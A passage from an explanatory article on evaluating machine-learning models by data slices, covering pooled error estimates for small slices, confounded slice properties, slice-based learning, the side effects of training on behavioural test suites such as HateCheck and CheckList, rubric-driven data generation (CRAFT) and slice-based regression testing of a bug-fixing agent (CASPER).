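| 2,000 | 40% | 0.95 | 39% |

With 20 labels, pooling makes a serious failure look mild. A slice with a 40% error rate lies six times as far from the average as is typical, so the calculation treats such a slice as almost impossible and attributes most of the excess to chance.

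Researchers usually judge pooling by its average error across groups, as *SureMap* (2024) does, but that average can improve while the estimate for a weak slice gets worse. *Model-based metrics* (2021) found that pooled estimates for small groups were often more accurate and had much narrower confidence intervals. However, pooling makes the estimates depend on one another, so new data about one slice can change the reported rate for another.

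The benefit of pulling estimates depends mainly on what they are pulled towards. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 language model on 34 types of task, with about 27 graded questions for each. The typical error of the ordinary estimates was 8.2 percentage points, and pooling them towards a single average barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also used earlier models' results on the same questions and let task types from the same benchmark share more information. They warn that a badly chosen statistical model does most harm in the smallest groups, whose estimates depend on it most.

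*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) presents a related method designed for groups with fewer than 25 observations. Whichever method developers choose, they should report the measured rate and the number of labels beside the pooled estimate. Eight errors in 20 is a good reason to label more of that slice, but readers would miss it if the report gave only the pooled estimate of 15%.

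### Overlapping slices and causes

A statistical test can establish that errors are more common in a slice without identifying the property responsible. In the JANUS audit, five of the six confirmed properties involve long chains. Each combination contains only long-chain questions, while its comparison group contains all the short-chain ones, so the table doesn't establish that long chains, similar names and flattened tables are separate problems.

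A fairer comparison looks only at the 80 long-chain questions. The published figures imply these error rates:

| Second property | Long chain with it | Long chain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect question | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| Similar names | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| Flattened tables | 57.5% | 72.5% |

Among long-chain questions, the model did slightly better with similar names and considerably better with flattened tables. A developer who changed the layout because of the confirmed slice "long chain, flattened tables" might have made the results worse. Even these differences could easily be chance, since with 40 questions in each group, a gap of 15 points is only about 1.4 standard errors.

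Comparing within groups works only if the data contains enough examples of each property without the other. If every long-chain question also came with a longer document, no analysis of those results could separate their effects. The developers would have to change one property at a time, as in the earlier example of foreign currency amounts. Repantis and colleagues could vary chain length because they built the documents themselves, but customers' messages rarely come in pairs that differ in only one property.

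## Does fixing a weak slice fix the problem behind it?

Developers who have confirmed a weak slice can try to repair it by adding training data for it, correcting its labels, giving the model extra capacity for it, or training the model on the tests it failed. Any of these can lower the measured error rate without removing the cause, and can also make the model worse at something else.

A small rise in errors outside the slice can cancel the gain from fixing it. Suppose a repair halves the bank assistant's error rate on lost cards, from 40% to 20%. Lost cards make up 2% of queries, so the overall error rate falls by 0.4 percentage points. If the error rate on other queries rises by more than 0.41 points, the assistant makes more mistakes than before. Developers could easily miss such a rise, because with 1,000 labelled queries from outside the slice, the standard error of the measured error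 rate is 0.54 points.

### Extra capacity for a slice

Training a separate model for each slice is expensive if there are hundreds of slices. Slice-based learning, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead adds small modules to one shared model. Suppose the bank's model decides whether a message is urgent. The method then has six steps:

1. Developers write slicing functions, for example one for lost cards and one for negation. The functions can be imprecise and can overlap.
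2. The shared model converts each message into a list of numbers, its representation.
3. For each slice, a membership predictor learns from the slicing function's output to estimate whether a message belongs to the slice.
4. For each slice, another module converts the shared representation into a slice representation. It learns to predict urgency only from messages that the slicing function selects, so it specialises in them.
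5. The model combines the slice representations in a weighted sum, along with one for a "base slice" that contains every message.
6. A final layer predicts urgency from this sum.

The weights depend on how likely the message is to belong to each slice and how confident each slice's own prediction is:

weights = softmax(membership score + size of prediction score)

Softmax converts any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If the combined scores for a message are 3.5 for lost cards, −2 for negation and 2.5 for the base slice, the weights are about 73%, 0.3% and 27%. Training minimises the sum of the model's errors on the final prediction, on slice membership and on the slices' own predictions. After training, the model runs without the slicing functions, so they can be slow or depend on private data.

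On the artificial data described at the start, the method raised the F1 scores in the two small regions from 52.94 to 91.18 and from 68.75 to 81.25. The gains on real data were smaller, except on the slices that improved most:

| Task | Overall score, before | Overall score, after | Average slice gain | Largest slice gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 57.8 | 58.3 | 2.5 | 19.0 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 67.0 | 69.5 | 4.6 | 10.9 |
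| Detecting cyclists in video | 39.4 | 40.9 | 2.3 | 15.6 |

The grammar scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the others are F1 scores. The paper's abstract gives 4.6 points as an overall gain, but in the results it is the average slice gain on the second task. The test set for that task had only 275 examples, so its slices were small and the largest gain is probably exaggerated. A simpler design, which gave each slice its own output layer and weighted weak slices more heavily in training, reached 69.4 overall on the same task.

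These results date from the BERT era, as does Overton's gain of over 50 F1 points on a rare slice, which came from the same method. Extra capacity also can't supply information missing from the training data. If annotators labelled lost-card messages inconsistently, a module that specialises in those messages will learn the inconsistency.

### Training on the failing tests

Developers may want to train on a template-based test suite because it contains thousands of labelled examples of the behaviour that needs repair. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) studied what a model learns from this training. They trained BERT on one of two collections of tweets and then on part of HateCheck, a hate speech test suite with 29 functions in 11 classes.

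In one experiment, they left out one function at a time, trained the model on half of the remaining cases and tested it on the missing function. In others, they left out every case about one of the seven groups, or a whole class of related functions, such as both functions on negation.

Accuracy rose significantly on the left-out functions and groups, and rose more on groups, probably because HateCheck uses the same templates for every group. Accuracy fell slightly on left-out classes, but the change could easily be chance (p = 0.72 and 0.17 for the two collections). The models had learned something that applied beyond individual templates but not to unrelated functions.

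The models also became significantly worse at classifying ordinary tweets. One tweet was a harmless request for a scholarship, typed with spaces between the letters. The model gave the correct label a probability of 98.5% before training on HateCheck and 1.4% afterwards. All of HateCheck's cases with altered spelling or spacing are hateful, so the model had apparently learned to treat odd spacing as a sign of hate.

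In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023), the same researchers, Luz de Araujo and Roth, applied this design to three CheckList suites, for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. They first trained BERT models on ordinary data, then continued training on either the suite alone or a mixture of the suite and the ordinary data.

After training on the suite alone, the reading model passed most new cases of the kinds it had trained on, but its share of exactly correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some models trained this way answered ordinary questions with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing at all. A model that always gives the same useless answer still passes invariance tests.

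The mixture largely prevented this. Luz de Araujo and Roth publish a score that combines the suite's pass rate with the result on ordinary data, and it implies these pass rates for the mixture:

| Suite | Before | Functions used in training | Left-out function | Left-out class | Ordinary data, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 61% | 97% | 89% | 72% | 91.7%, 90.8% |
| Duplicate questions | 63% | 97% | 70% | 65% | 91.3%, 91.8% |
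| Reading comprehension | 56% | 97% | 58% | 51% | 84.6%, 83.4% |

Performance on the left-out classes clearly improved only for sentiment, and that may be partly because the suite gave the model its first examples of neutral sentences. A developer who instead set aside random cases from each suite would see a 97% pass rate on all three and might conclude that every weakness was gone.

Training on one function can even worsen performance on a closely related one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but swapping the names in "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" changes the meaning. A model trained only on the first kind of pair may learn that swapped names always indicate a duplicate, and so get the second kind wrong. Models sometimes did better on a function when the researchers left both it and the related one out of training. The researchers advise against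 training on behavioural tests with current methods.

### What an independent test has to change

Before a repair, a suite's failure rate is evidence about a capability because the developers haven't trained the model to pass the suite. Afterwards, a pass may show only that the model has learned the templates. Suppose a model gets 40% of negated messages wrong and fails 40% of a suite whose templates cover a quarter of the ways customers use negation. If training fixes only the forms in the templates, the suite's failure rate drops to zero, but the error rate on real negated messages drops only to 30%.

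A held-out suite needs sentence forms and topics that the training cases lacked, not just new names in the same templates. It should preferably come from a different author or generating model, since the tested model can learn the patterns in either one's writing. It also needs cases in which a familiar cue goes with the opposite label, such as harmless texts with spaces between the letters. In AdaTest, one repair overcorrected and made a model label nearly all statements about immigration neutral. That repair would have looked successful if the new tests had not included strong opinions on the subject.

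Developers also need real inputs from the slice, to see whether the repair helps users, and ordinary inputs from outside it, to see whether the repair makes other results worse. If they use a held-out suite to choose between ten possible repairs, the chosen repair's result on that suite will be too favourable, so they need new cases for the final measurement.

### Turning a diagnosis into training data

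With general-purpose language models, developers can generate new training examples from a description of the weakness instead of reusing the failed tests. CRAFT, a method from Scale AI, starts from rubrics, lists of requirements that a good answer must meet (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, *CRAFT*, 2026). A rubric for a finance question might require the answer to identify the correct line of a cash-flow statement before calculating a ratio. A single grade would hide cases where the model meets that requirement but fails another on the same question.

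A language model describes the capability that each requirement tests, and the software groups similar descriptions into a tree. An automatic judge marks the tested model's answers against every requirement. CRAFT then picks the groups with the lowest pass rates, considering only groups with more than 30 requirements. For each weak group, a language model writes 40 new prompts and a teacher model answers them. Training uses about 1,000 of these examples, enough for roughly 25 groups.

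Gupta and colleagues tested the method on four open models with four to eight billion parameters. They diagnosed weaknesses on 1,161 finance and legal prompts with 20,443 requirements, and measured the results on 13 other benchmarks. For comparison, they generated the same amount of data from weak groups chosen by EvalTree, which groups whole questions, and from random prompts in the same field.

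CRAFT had the best average on the finance benchmarks for all four models. On the legal benchmarks, it was best for three models and within random variation of the best alternative for the fourth. The random comparison matters because any extra finance data might improve a model's finance scores. Testing on separate benchmarks is also more convincing than rerunning the diagnostic questions. But an average over benchmarks doesn't show whether the diagnosed weaknesses improved, and it can hide a loss on one benchmark. Errors by the judge can also lead CRAFT to generate training data for a weakness that doesn't exist.

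Sometimes the training data isn't the cause of a weak slice. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a model at Baidu that improved on 15 of 16 benchmarks after further training but fell from 47.27 to 25.14 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Adding more reasoning data would have been the obvious fix.

The researchers grouped the BBH questions by the form of answer they required and found large losses even on multiple-choice questions. They then read the answers. On questions with a fixed set of options, the text that reached the scoring program began with the correct answer 69% of the time, up from 50%. But the model usually kept writing after the correct answer, so the scoring program rejected it. The further training had left out the signal that teaches a model to stop. Restoring that signal raised the BBH score to 66.44 with no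 change to the data.

Their second case was a weakness in competition mathematics. The researchers classified problems by the operations needed to solve them, such as counting or keeping track of constraints. They looked for combinations of operations on which the model failed and selected synthetic training examples with the same combinations. They then gave the model 128 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2025 and 2026 editions of the AIME, an American competition. The number of problems it answered correctly at least once rose from two to eight (6.67% to 26.67%) for 2025 and from zero to eight (0% to 26.67%) for 2026.

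Li and colleagues report that general scores were essentially unchanged. The model clearly improved, but the baseline is the model before this training, so the increase includes any gain that untargeted mathematics examples would also have produced. The diagnosis also came from the evaluation problems, so a new competition would better test whether the model had learned the operations in general.

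### Rerunning tests after a change

Regression testing means rerunning existing tests after a change to find out what has stopped working. Developers need it after making a repair, editing a prompt or switching to another language model. In ordinary software, one newly failed test usually indicates a fault, but it is weaker evidence with a language model because the model's answers vary. The overall score can also hide a decline in one slice.

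Rerunning a whole suite can also be expensive. CASPER reruns a few cases from each slice and uses the results to decide which slices to examine first (Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*). The researchers tested it on an agent, a language model that can run commands, whose task was to fix 500 reported software bugs. CASPER works in five steps:

1. It takes the old version's results and logs for all 500 bugs and computes ten measures of how the agent worked, such as the share of its steps spent on testing.
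2. It searches for a division into small slices, here of 5 to 19 bugs, in which the agent worked similarly and either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.
3. After a change, it reruns one to four bugs from each slice.
4. A classifier trained on earlier changes predicts whether each slice got worse, improved or stayed the same. It uses the change in the failure rate and the fraction of the slice that was rerun.
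5. CASPER ranks the slices, with predicted regressions first. Within each category, it puts first the slices where the agent's behaviour changed most in ways associated with success or failure.

The table shows the results for four changes. The last two columns show how much better CASPER's ranking was than a random order at finding regressed slices early. The measure is the area under the curve that plots regressed slices found against slices examined.

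| Change | Bugs fixed, before and after | Slices that got worse | Of these, recognised by the classifier | Gain, one rerun per slice | Gain, four reruns per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4%, 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 80% | 8% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 71.4%, 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 66% | 14% | 46% |
| First prompt edit | 56.4%, 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 88% | 34% | 43% |
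| Second prompt edit | 37.8%, 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 75% | 27% | 44% |

Three of the changes raised the overall score, but each also made between 7 and 13 slices worse. Muse and colleagues don't report the time or money saved, but rerunning one bug per slice takes 52 or 60 runs instead of 500, and rerunning four per slice takes 208 or 240. Developers also have to spend time examining the slices at the top of the list.

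The classifier missed between 12% and 34% of the regressed slices. Some misses are unavoidable with small samples. If the system newly fails on one bug in a slice of ten, rerunning four at random has only a 40% chance of including it. Random order is also a weak baseline, because it ignores the rerun results. The study doesn't test whether CASPER beats simply ranking slices by the number of new failures in the same sample.

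Some of the regressions may not be real. The study counts any rise in a slice's failure rate as a regression, even a single extra failure. CASPER also deliberately creates slices in which the old version nearly always succeeded, so chance can raise their failure rates much more than it can lower them. A second run of the unchanged version would show how many slices appear to regress by chance.

CASPER groups bugs by how the agent worked on them, so the bugs in a slice may share no obvious subject or type. Developers who find a real regression still have to read the cases and logs to work out what to repair.
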